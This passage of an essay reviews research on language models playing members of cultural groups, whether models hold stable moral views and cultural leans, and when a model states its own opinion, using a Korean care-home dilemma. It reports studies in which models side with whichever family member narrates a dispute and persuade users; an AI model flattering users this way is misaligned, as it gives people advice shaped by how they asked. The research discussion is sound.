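If 60 percent of answers are "yes", the average penalty is lowest, at about 0.67, when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. The penalty rises to about 1.23 if the model is 95 percent sure of "yes". Pretraining therefore rewards a model for reproducing the split rather than always choosing the majority answer.

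Later training is a more likely cause. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) connects it with "mode collapse", in which a model keeps giving the same few answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model gave the same answer 200 times in a row, although it could correctly describe a 70–30 split when asked.

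To make GPT-4's answers more varied, Wang and colleagues raised its temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, from 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.4. The answers matched the variety of human answers only at 1.4, when the model wrote nonsense, and only on a measure that counts unusual words, which are common in nonsense.

### Whether newer models do better

These findings cover identity groups within one country and models more than three years old. Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would not easily overcome the problems as long as developers trained them in the same way. Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison of members, imitators and personas on models from 2025 or 2026, though other studies have tested parts of it. It is therefore uncertain how far misportrayal persists.

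*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had five models describe themselves as members of various groups. Non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas used more "marked" words, which set a group's descriptions apart from others, and their descriptions varied less. But on opinion questions, Black personas came closest to real answers and White personas were furthest away. How stereotyped a persona sounds can therefore be a poor guide to how accurate its opinions are.

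*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,512 personas written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 with answers by real people. The models mentioned race disproportionately often and overused culturally coded language. They described oversimplified lives in elaborate sentences, and a positive tone often hid the stereotypes. The researchers call this "algorithmic othering" because it makes minority identities more visible but less authentic. The models date from 2024, so the results update Wang and colleagues' findings but are not evidence about current models.

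*Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper by Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, compared how 193 human annotators and five open models rated 50 identity groups. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than people did, and groups such as White heterosexual men more positively. The researchers measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the models' ratings would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of human ratings. The gap was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline taken from variation within the human ratings.

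The researchers also checked whether the models were about equally accurate for different groups. All five models fell below the researchers' four-fifths threshold for nationality, language, race, disability and socio-economic status. The models were rating groups, not speaking as members, so the study doesn't directly test personas. But a model that plays a member of a group may draw on the same associations.

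Flattening has clearly persisted beyond the models of 2023. In a September 2026 Pew Research Center report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues tested simulated copies of survey respondents. The copies estimated American public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to the chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. If the same happened when a user asked about Korea, the model would overstate how much Koreans agree with each other and how much they differ from everyone else.

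*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) tested eight models, most of them small and open, on whole populations of personas. In free text, the models kept a persona's gender and country but dropped age and social class. A prompt for a 78-year-old widow who worked in a Daegu textile mill could therefore produce answers that reflected only that she was a Korean woman. The models that followed their personas most faithfully exaggerated differences in personality far beyond human levels, and larger models in one family did so more than smaller ones. The test included none of the leading proprietary models. But *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate an understudied national population, and the simulated answers also differed meaningfully from people's.

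### The case for simulating groups

Researchers began simulating groups because the early results looked good. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions of real participants in American surveys and had it answer in their place. They called the results "silicon samples".

Their argument starts from the fact that people who write online are not a representative sample of any country. Suppose that 30 percent of adults are over 60 and that 40 percent of them disapprove of care homes, compared with 20 percent of younger adults. Overall disapproval is then

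0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.26

A researcher can take the shares of older and younger adults from a census, so it doesn't matter that older people write less online. The rates of disapproval have to come from the model. If the model exaggerates the rate among older adults to 80 percent, the total rises to 38 percent, and even a perfect census won't correct the error. Misportrayal and flattening are both errors of this kind.

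Argyle and colleagues therefore proposed four tests that a model should pass first. Its answers should be indistinguishable from human ones, let readers infer the persona's background, follow naturally from the persona's description, and show the same relationships between background, ideas and behaviour as human data. In one study, people and GPT-3 each listed four words describing Democrats or Republicans. Judges thought 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's were written by people.

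That is a striking result for a model from 2020, but describing the other party in four words invites stereotypes, so a model that had learned what Republicans write about Democrats would do well at it. Argyle and colleagues limited their claims to American politics and wrote that their results did not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) tested how well four models could answer survey questions as particular Egyptians and Americans. It matched 303 World Values Survey participants from each country on sex, age, class, education and marital status. The models answered 30 of the survey's questions as each person, and the comparison left out answers on which a matched Egyptian and American agreed. The models chose the real participant's answer 34 percent of the time for Americans and 27 percent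 for Egyptians. They were less accurate for working-class and less educated people.

The researchers then tried "anthropological prompting", which asks a model to reason about insider (emic) and outsider (etic) perspectives before it answers. This raised GPT-3.5's exact matches for Egyptians from 24.4 to 28.4 percent. The gain was small, and GPT-3.5 is long out of date. According to a summary in *MillStone* (2025), later research found models erratic at taking a cultural perspective even with optimised prompts.

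A country label does make simulated answers somewhat more accurate, though. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an analysis of a large European survey that compared simulated national averages with real ones. Without a country label, the median correlation across questions was −0.03, so the simulated averages generally didn't help predict which countries scored higher. With the label, the median was 0.52, though the correlation varied a lot between questions. A Korean persona is therefore likely to differ from a German one in roughly the right direction on many questions, but a user can't tell from the answers which ones.

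### Agents built from interviews

The best results come from simulating people who have talked about themselves at length. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer asked each person about their life and views for about two hours. The participants then took surveys and played games for real money. Two weeks later they answered the same survey questions again, because people don't always give the same answers twice.

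The researchers have since rerun the simulations on a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They gave it different amounts of information about each person and had it predict that person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
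| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A demographic profile, which is what most persona prompts contain, was barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. The interview added nine points to the profile's score, but it didn't help with the money games, where the simulated people acted more like textbook earnings maximisers than the real people did.

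Park and colleagues also ran the test that comes closest to measuring misportrayal by a recent model. They checked whether a simulation agreed more with the person it simulated or with a prediction from that person's age, gender, race, ideology and party. Simulations based on a paragraph the person had written about themselves agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 points. Simulations based on the interview and survey answers agreed more with the person, by 3.6 points.

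Flattening also shrank but didn't disappear. Answers based on demographic profiles varied 70 percent as much as real answers, and those based on interviews and surveys varied 87 percent as much. The older GPT-4o showed little flattening with demographic profiles, so newer models aren't better in every respect.

Three of the researchers have co-founded a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it, though they designed the study and collected the data earlier. The study's original headline result was that the simulations were 85 percent as accurate as people's own repeated answers. On the same scale, predicting the most common answer for everyone would now score about 75 percent (59.3 divided by 79.5).

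Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) made this criticism systematic in *Item-Mean Surrogates* by splitting each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If people rate their trust in doctors at 3 on average and one woman says 5, her deviation is 2. In four datasets, models predicted the averages fairly well but explained only 2 to 11 percent of the variation in the deviations. Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than the model in all four datasets.

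Some of that deviation is noise, since people change their answers from one month to the next. Using a dataset in which people answered twice, about four weeks apart, Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61 percent of the variation was stable. Very little of the stable variation came from people who give high answers to everything. Most of it was specific to the question, as when someone trusts doctors but not hospitals, and the model recovered only about a tenth of this question-specific variation.

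These findings fit with those of Park and colleagues better than they seem to. Ahn and colleagues note that a persona can help only when its information relates to the question, and their model did much better on questions about policies than on other topics. Park and colleagues' interviews included explicit answers to about one in ten survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. A model can infer much more about a woman's views on care homes from her ten-minute description of nursing her mother than from her age and home town.

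Ahn and colleagues also rescored some of Argyle and colleagues' predictions. GPT-3's answers varied almost exactly as much as human answers, while those in the other three datasets, all from later models, varied only 49 to 63 percent as much. GPT-3 predicted text and had not yet been trained as an assistant, so the result supports the idea that later training causes flattening. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from four questions about one American election.

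### Why an interviewed person is not a culture

Park and colleagues can check their simulation of a woman they have interviewed against her own answers. A model playing "a 45-year-old woman from Daegu" isn't simulating a particular person, so researchers can't check its answers this way. They can compare many such personas with a survey of real women, but they can't call any single answer right or wrong, because some woman in Daegu would probably give it.

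A model given an interview transcript also has one respondent's own words, known to be theirs, which avoids the problem Wang and colleagues identified. With a cultural persona, the model has only a label and fills in the rest from whatever it has learned about people with that label. The interviewed Americans agreed to take part, on terms that allow only academic use of their data, but nobody could give such consent for Koreans in general.

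A developer could try to simulate Korea from interviews with many Koreans. The sample would have to include the care workers, the residents and the Vietnamese-born wives as well as people who like taking surveys. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites a review of 63 persona studies in which only 35 percent reported anything about how representative their personas were. Park and colleagues also warn that a simulation can predict each person well and still understate how much people differ.

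The interviews were all in English, so it isn't known whether the method would work as well in Korean. A Korean version would also cost a lot, since the American participants received $60 each for the interview and first surveys. Anyone who had recruited a thousand Koreans could ask them about care homes directly. The simulation would become useful later, for questions nobody had thought to ask them.

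*Personas Are Not People* traces flattening to treating identity as a fixed attribute, when the same person behaves differently in different situations. Better sampling wouldn't solve this problem. A daughter might defend the care home to her brother and apologise for it to her aunt later that day. A prompt that gives her a single attitude would miss this, however many details it adds.

### Where a persona is defensible

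A persona is easiest to defend when nobody will treat its answers as evidence about the group. A novelist who asks a model to voice a Korean daughter needs only a believable character, and the main risk is cliché. *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared ten AI-generated user profiles, the kind designers use to imagine customers, with ten written by people. Readers found the AI-generated ones clearer and more informative, but more positive and stereotypical. The novelist should therefore ask several Koreans what seems false in the passage, and never publish it as testimony.

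A hospital could use a model to let nurses practise talking with families about a transfer to a care home. This kind of rehearsal needs a range of characters more than a typical one. Wang and colleagues tested which prompts produce the widest range of answers. Every model could reach that range without a label such as race or gender, and invented personal details usually worked best. So the trainer should vary the circumstances, with characters such as a son who pays but never visits, a mother who wants to go, and a daughter who has promised not to send her. Staff who know such families should review the scripts, and the trainer should tell the nurses before they start that the characters are invented, so that they don't expect the next Korean family they meet to be like the one they practised with.

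Wang and colleagues accept personas as a supplement in pilot studies, where a researcher tries out questions before putting them to people. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* accepts them for quickly testing hypotheses, provided that researchers validate the results against human data. Simulation can work well for these purposes. According to *Answering the persona, not the person*, one method reproduced how people ranked new personal-care products in 57 surveys, with about 90 percent of the reliability of asking the same people twice. But predicting whether people would buy a new toothpaste is much simpler than predicting whether they would move their mother into a care home.

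The researcher can use a simulated pilot to find confusing questions and perhaps to guess the direction of an effect. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models got the direction right while exaggerating or distorting the size. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites research in which 68 to 83 percent of effects absent in people were statistically significant in synthetic data.

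A simulated effect is therefore a poor guide to how many people to recruit. Even with interviews and survey answers to draw on, Park and colleagues' simulations overestimated effects by a median factor of 4.9. Because the number of participants a study needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, a researcher who relied on an effect overestimated that much would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required. The researcher should also choose the model, its settings and the details in each persona before seeing any results, since *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) identifies these as choices that could change the outcome. The researcher should then run a small trial with real Koreans, partly because they can point out that a question makes no sense, whereas a persona will usually answer it anyway.

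## Giving the model's own view: whether it has one and when to state it

A daughter who asks "Is it wrong to put my mother in a care home?" may want to know what the model thinks, rather than hear from a persona or read a survey of opinions. If Marks, Lindsey and Olah are right about how assistants work, the view she gets will be that of the Assistant, the character that post-training draws out of the model. But if the Assistant tells her no and tells her brother yes when he asks the same question an hour later, it doesn't have a view on the question.

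### What counts as a view

A model's view can be defined by its behaviour. A model has a view on a question if its answer stays the same when someone rewords the question, reverses the options or translates it, and is consistent with its other answers. A conditional answer, such as "Not if she agreed to it and the home is good", also counts as a view if the model gives the same conditions each time and applies them to new cases.

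This definition leaves open whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) similarly credit a model with a belief if doing so helps to explain and predict its behaviour. They allow that these may be only "quasi-beliefs", which play some of the same roles as beliefs. The daughter needs to know whether phrasing her question differently would have changed the advice, not whether the model has beliefs in the fuller sense.

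Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas and asked for 16 different outputs on each case. In one area the cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease. Some prompts asked how likely the disease was, others whether to test the patient, and others whether to accept a bet at stated odds. If a model acts as though it holds a belief about a patient, a single number z, between 0 and 1, should account for all 16 outputs. For yes-or-no decisions they assumed that

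ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β ln(z/(1 − z))

where P is the probability that the model says yes. The number α sets how strong the belief must be before yes becomes the likelier answer, and β sets how sharply the answer depends on the belief. Suppose α is 0. If β is 3, a belief of 0.6 gives a 77 percent chance of yes, and a belief of 0.8 gives 98 percent. If β is 0.5, the chances are 55 and 67 percent, so knowing the belief hardly helps anyone predict the answer.

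Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's outputs to predict the others. Their predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time for highly capable models, but were much worse for weaker ones. It therefore makes sense to describe strong models as having beliefs about whether a patient is ill, though moral questions may not work the same way as these factual ones. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief can change while it reasons, so a view may belong to one conversation more than to the model as a whole.

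### How stable moral answers are

Rewording a moral question usually makes little difference. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) collected about 129,000 verdicts on everyday disputes from four older models. Superficial changes to the text flipped 7.5 percent of the verdicts, about the same rate as showing the models the same text again. Newer models are at least as steady. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families gave the same verdict on both versions of a reworded scenario in at least 90 percent of pairs. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical decisions involving conflicting values. Even heavy paraphrasing changed fewer than 9 percent of decisions on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from asking the same question again.

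The evidence on option order is more mixed. Most models in *ABHBench* (2026) showed no significant effect of order on their moral choices. But *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether five models' choices formed a consistent ranking of moral principles, which is a harder test because a few changed choices can change a whole ranking. In 8 of 30 sets of dilemmas, reversing the options changed whether the model passed one of the consistency tests. Even GPT-5.2, the most stable model, kept the same ranking in only three of its six sets.

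A larger problem is that a model's verdict can depend on who tells the story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, retelling a dispute from another point of view changed 24.3 percent of verdicts, although the content stayed the same. A daughter might say her brother never helps and now objects to the care home. Her brother might say she made up her mind before anyone else could speak. If the model agrees with each of them, it is agreeing out of habit and has no view of the family's situation.

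A test that only changes the order of the options would miss the model's habit of siding with the narrator. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training a model to argue about moral questions cut the share of verdicts that flipped with option order from 14.3 to 6.6 percent. But the trained model still sided with the narrator from both perspectives in 44.0 percent of cases, compared with 45.3 percent before. Four well-chosen examples in the prompt worked better than the training, lowering the figure to 26.8 percent.

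The form of the question also affects the view a model gives. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* compared three structured ways of asking for a verdict, and only 35.7 percent of model-scenario combinations gave the same result under all three. According to *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), wording affects the values models report more than the decisions they make in particular scenarios. So asking a model to advise particular families is a better way to learn its view of care homes than asking it to rate the importance of filial duty from one to five.

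The verdicts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* changed most in ambiguous cases. A current model probably has a stable view about a mother with advanced dementia who chose the care home while she still could. It may well have none about a mother who begs to stay at home while her daughter is close to collapse. If it has none, it can say so. Many thoughtful people have no settled view of that case either.

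### The default lean

A model's default lean is the set of cultural values that its answers favour when nobody has specified a culture or persona. A model can have such a lean without having a settled view on a particular question.

The best-known measurement is now mainly of historical interest. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues put ten questions from international values surveys to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. They placed the models on a map of 107 countries and territories with two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival to self-expression. All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was nearest to Finland and farthest from Jordan.

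However, Tao and colleagues had given the models a thin persona by telling them to answer as "an average human being" or something similar. A model that gives a Finn's answers in that role is misreporting the average human's views, which doesn't show that it would advise a user as a Finn would. Naming a country in the prompt brought the later models' answers closer to that country's for 71 to 81 percent of countries, but naming Finland moved GPT-4o's answers much further from Finns' answers.

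Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubted that such surveys measure anything stable. They gave five models 180 opinion questions and changed only the format, for instance by reversing the answer scale or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. Averaging over ten descriptions of the respondent, as Tao and colleagues did, doesn't protect a result against changes in format.

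Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When every answer expressed a preference, the model seemed to rank countries. When they added "No preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose it every time. Similarly, a questionnaire that offered only "wrong" and "not wrong" could create an opinion about care homes that the model would not otherwise express.

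The models in that study date from 2024, and Khan and colleagues don't claim that measuring a lean is impossible. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) measured one while rotating the options, so a tendency to pick the first answer couldn't explain the result. Its 304 questions covered food, family and leisure, and each had four equally valid answers from different cultures, drawn from 12 cultures in total. After an adjustment for how often each culture appeared, British and American answers together made up about 35 percent of six models' choices, compared with an equal share of 17 percent. South Korean answers made up about 10 percent, slightly more than their equal share of 8, while answers from Ethiopia and northern Nigeria made up 3 percent each.

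Telling the models where the user lived, and that the user wanted something locally appropriate, raised the share of local choices to between 50 and 66 percent. But it helped the favoured cultures most, so the gap between them and the neglected ones grew. The questions were all in English and concerned everyday habits, and assuming that people eat cereal for breakfast doesn't show that a model has any opinion about what children owe their parents.

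In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What values shape family life?" in 24 languages and told them to pick a place. The models mostly picked a country where the question's language is official. Among other countries, five of the eight picked Japan most often. This shows which countries the models choose as examples, but a model that illustrates family duty with Japan doesn't necessarily share Japanese values.

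Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also looked at when in training the preference appears. Models that had only been pretrained spread their choices more evenly. In some open models, whose training stages they could examine separately, the choices became concentrated on Japan and the United States during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model on example answers. The preference may therefore come partly from developers' decisions as well as from what people have written online.

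Advice is the best place to look for a lean that would affect the daughter. Jeripity Venkata gave three models ten dilemmas, including one close to hers, in which an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need support at home. Across all ten, the models' advice scored 0.76 points more individualist on a five-point scale than survey answers from the same countries. Advice to Korean users averaged about 3.9, compared with 3.3 for the surveys.

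The size of this gap is doubtful. Jeripity Venkata compared the dilemma about ageing parents with survey answers about obedience, a different subject. His conversion of the survey answers also gives Japan the maximum score of 5.00 on divorce, which taken literally would mean that every Japanese respondent gave the most accepting answer. But one of the two models that scored the advice also rated how far it promoted personal autonomy, and the average was about 4.6 out of 5. The exception was advice about challenging a manager, where the models were more deferential than the survey answers would suggest, so "individualist" describes their advice on family life better than their advice on work.

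### Whether the lean changes with language

A model that leans one way in English and another in Korean may have no view of its own. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found such a difference between English and Chinese. Both OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, gave more weight to the group in Chinese and to the individual in English. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* reports that when asked to choose an insurance slogan, GPT favoured one about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your future" in English. Telling the models in English to "assume the role of a Chinese person" also shifted their answers towards Chinese patterns, so a persona prompt can have the same effect without a change of language.

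Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, tested eight models with more questions and found that the language made almost no difference overall. They could not repeat the original study exactly because Lu and colleagues had not released their test items. One of their experiments also told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could have hidden a difference that appears when nobody specifies a culture. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, declined their reply, saying that it did not fundamentally challenge the conclusions.

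In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, a third group, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), gave American and Chinese models eight tasks on which Americans and East Asians tend to differ. The differences they found were often the reverse of those between people. An American image generator drew landscapes with more objects than a Chinese one did, although East Asian people usually include more. English prompts sometimes drew more attention to context than Chinese ones, also the reverse of the human pattern. The prompt's language and the model's origin can affect an answer, but neither reliably predicts which way it will lean.

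Newer models don't share a single outlook either. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight of them 42 questions about human nature, morality and society. The models agreed on about half of the 119 possible positions. They disagreed about tradition as a source of knowledge and about collectivism, which only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed. Both issues are relevant to care homes. Even the instruction "You are a tax accountant" moved the models towards accepting hierarchical authority. A daughter who asks the assistant in her bank's app might therefore get a different view from one who asks the same model elsewhere.

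### Whether each culture is right by its own standards

Suppose that a model leans towards individual choice and a Korean family towards duty. If the model withholds its view on the grounds that care homes are right for Finns and wrong for Koreans, it assumes moral relativism. This is the philosophical claim that an action is right or wrong only by the standards of some culture, and that no further standard exists by which to judge between cultures. Surveys showing that cultures differ can't establish that claim.

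The simplest form of relativism, in which the majority's opinion determines what is right, has awkward results. Most South Koreans in the Social Survey said in 1998 that the family was responsible for elderly parents, but by 2008 most no longer did. On this theory, a woman who thought in 1998 that the state should share the burden was wrong then, but the same view was right by 2008 because other people had changed their minds. The theory also can't determine what is right for a Korean Catholic in Los Angeles, who belongs to several cultures that disagree.

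Some disagreements between cultures are also about facts. A Korean who has seen understaffed care homes and a Finn who has seen good ones may reach opposite conclusions about them, even if both believe children must make sure their parents are safe and not lonely. If they visited the same home, they might agree about it.

The philosopher David Wong defends a more careful version in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He argues that some moralities are inadequate because they don't let people live and cooperate together, but that more than one can be adequate. Two families could then give different weights to duty and independence without either being mistaken, while a family that left a confused mother unwashed would be wrong anywhere. This is plausible for care homes. A model can still have a view, because "either choice can be right" is itself a view and rules some things out.

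Anthropologists have long argued about this. In 1947, while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association sent the UN a statement written largely by Melville Herskovits. The statement said that people develop through their culture, that values are relative to the culture they come from, and that science had found no way to rank cultures. It concluded that a declaration drawn from one culture's values would not apply to all of humanity.

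But the claim that nobody can rank cultures doesn't imply that everyone must respect them all, since respect is a moral value too. The philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Morality* (1972), called this kind of relativism "the anthropologist's heresy". Its supporters start from the claim that "right" only ever means right for a particular society, and end with a rule of tolerance that is supposed to bind every society.

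Two years after the defeat of Nazi Germany, the board had trouble keeping to its position. Its statement suggested that people living under governments that oppress them or conquer others could appeal to deeper values in their own culture. The anthropologist Julian Steward complained in 1948 that this looked like a loophole for condemning Germany.

In 1999 the association adopted a declaration that supported human rights. It said that people have a right to realise their capacity for culture as long as they do not diminish the same capacity in others. The association no longer held that outsiders can never judge, but it kept some of its earlier caution. It still preferred respect for concrete human differences to the abstract legal uniformity of the Western tradition.

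### D'Andrade and Scheper-Hughes

By then anthropologists were also arguing about whether moral judgement belonged in their work. Two essays published together in *Current Anthropology* in 1995 took opposite sides. In *Moral Models in Anthropology*, Roy D'Andrade argued that researchers should keep accounts of how the world works separate from judgements of what is good or bad in it, though he did not oppose doing good. He thought that anthropologists had moral authority only if they had got the facts right, and that judging people gets in the way of finding out what they are doing and why.

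Nancy Scheper-Hughes replied in *The Primacy of the Ethical* that anthropologists who set aside their moral judgement abroad were denying the people they studied something they would demand at home. She had worked as a community organiser in a shantytown in north-eastern Brazil and later returned as an anthropologist. The women there objected that she now only watched and asked questions, and wanted her to join their struggles again. She came to think that watching someone suffer and taking notes is also a moral choice.

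D'Andrade's advice suits a model explaining a Korean dispute. "The neighbours called it abandonment" is a report that someone can check, while "she abandoned her father" looks like a description and takes the neighbours' side. But his argument is no reason for the model to refuse when the daughter then asks what it thinks. He wanted researchers to separate reports from judgements, and a model can do that by giving the report first and its judgement afterwards.

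Scheper-Hughes gives a reason to answer, but her position was very different from a model's. She knew the women, they could confront her, and she had to face them again if her judgement turned out badly. A model has usually read only a few sentences by one member of the family, so it has good reason to ask questions and to say what its answer depends on.

### The case for keeping a view back

The strongest reason for a model to withhold its view is the number of people who would hear it. A neighbour who tells one daughter that care homes are fine may persuade her, but the next family has a different neighbour. If a million undecided families ask the same model and its answer sways 3% of them, 30,000 families move in the same direction. Bad advice from one neighbour can be offset by another neighbour's opposite mistake, but bad advice from the model would not be offset in this way.

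In experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models. The conversations changed people's opinions more than written messages did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The models had instructions to persuade, so the results are weaker evidence about the effect of an opinion that a user has asked for.

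A model can also influence people without saying that it is trying to. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025), about 300 American Democrats and Republicans talked freely with a liberal, conservative or neutral model before giving opinions and dividing up a city's budget. People tended to move towards their model's bias, even when it went against their own party.

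If many people take advice from similar models, they may also start to talk more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked Indian and American participants to write about topics such as food and festivals. The Indian participants wrote more like the Americans when a model gave them suggestions. The study measured writing, not moral belief, but a daughter who describes her mother's situation in a model's terms may come to judge it in those terms.

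The daughter's autonomy also matters. She will have to live with the decision, and she knows things about her mother that she hasn't told the model. A confident verdict may lead her to stop thinking too early, especially if she wants someone else to decide for her. But an adult who asks for an opinion has also made a choice, and refusing to answer "for her own good" doesn't obviously respect that choice.

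### The case for stating it

A model that doesn't state its view still has a default lean, which can affect everything else it writes. If a user asks only for the considerations, the model might begin with the daughter's exhaustion and her right to a life of her own, and mention *hyo* in the last line as a "cultural expectation". The list could favour the care home even if each point were accurate. A reader can argue with "I think the care home is the better choice" more easily than with the order of a list.

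Neutral language can also mislead. "There is no right answer, and it depends on your values" is a philosophical claim that many Koreans and many philosophers would reject, even though it sounds modest. It would also be bad advice if the daughter had mentioned that the staff tie her mother to the bed. People consult a doctor or an older friend partly because that person will tell them when they are about to make a mistake.

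Labelling a view as the model's own opinion doesn't fully protect the user from its influence, though. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, showed people advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both answers on different occasions. The advice swayed people even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and most of them said they would have judged the same way without it. The model should therefore give its reasons too, so that the daughter can find the one that doesn't apply to her mother.

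The reasons for withholding a view are strongest on questions that divide voters, such as whether Korea should raise taxes to pay for more care homes. A small push across millions of users could affect an election, and developers have their own rules for such cases, including OpenAI's rules on when a model may take a stance. The reasons for withholding it are much weaker when one person asks about her own family, wants an answer and can supply the facts. If the model has a stable view, it should normally give it. If its answer would change with the narrator or the language, it should say that it is undecided, because a confident opinion would result from how she happened to ask.

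### An honest answer about care homes

A Korean user might ask a model, "Do you think it's wrong to put an ageing parent in a care home?" It could reply:

"I don't think it's wrong in itself. I think you owe a parent good care and a real say in who gives it, but you don't have to give all of it yourself. I think it's wrong to move someone who clearly refuses when there is a workable way to look after them at home, or to stop visiting afterwards. If your mother wants to stay and you can't go on, I don't have a firm answer. Some people in Korea would put more weight on the family's duty than I do, and they may see something I've missed. Has she told you what she wants?"

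The answer uses "I think", never "we", and avoids implying that the model has parents. It mentions other people's views, but not as proof. Its two judgments that something is wrong are specific enough for the user to disagree with, and its final question is about the fact most likely to change the advice.

The answer "I don't think it's wrong in itself" is honest only if it is the model's view. A developer could test this by giving the model the same family's story as told by the daughter, her brother and their mother, in Korean and in English. If the model tells the daughter that the move is fine and tells the mother that it is a betrayal, then the answer is not its view.

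## Choosing a role and making it plain in the answer

When a user asks "Do you think it's wrong to put an ageing parent in a care home?", the words "do you think" show that the user wants the model's own view. Many questions contain no such clue, so the model has to work out which role the user needs. It will sometimes guess wrong, and the user can only notice this if the answer shows which role the model took.

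### How to choose a role

The model can begin by asking what would make its answer fail. A journalist in Berlin who asks how Koreans feel about care homes needs a report, which fails if it is mistaken about Koreans. A playwright who wants a speech for a Korean daughter needs the model to speak as that character, and the speech fails if a Korean audience wouldn't believe in her. A real daughter who asks for advice needs the model's own view, which fails if its reasons are bad.

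When an answer could fail in more than one way, the model has to consider who is asking and what they will do with the answer. A student writing about Korean families, a nurse about to meet one and a son in Incheon might all type "Is it wrong to put a parent in a care home?" The student will cite the answer, the nurse will rely on it when she meets the family, and the son has to decide about his own mother. Earlier messages often show who is asking. If they don't, the model can ask, or it can give a short report followed by its own view. Asking makes more sense when a wrong guess could do harm, as with the nurse.

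The model should also consider whether a report would serve the user better than what they asked for. A nurse might tell a model to "answer as a typical Korean daughter" because she wants to know what to expect from one. A report would help her more, because she could check it and because models describe how opinion divides within a group more accurately than they act it out. Meister and colleagues found this with American groups. The model can offer her the report and still play the daughter if she wants to practise the conversation.

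A report is no use to the playwright, though, and it can be an evasion when the son asks for advice. He may already know what his neighbours think and want help from someone who isn't one of them.

A report is the best default when users want to learn about a group. The model's own view suits users who want advice or ask what it thinks, if that view is stable. Speaking as an imagined member of the group suits fiction and rehearsal. The model should speak on a group's behalf only when the group has approved the words, which will be rare.

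### Who stands behind the words

In *Footing*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1979) argued that the word "speaker" covers three roles. The animator utters the words, the author chooses the sentiments and the wording, and the principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to them. One person usually fills all three roles in ordinary conversation, but Goffman mentions simultaneous interpreting as a case where they separate. If a politician says "I will resign tomorrow", the interpreter repeats the sentence in another language, and a speechwriter may have written it, but only the politician is committed to resigning.

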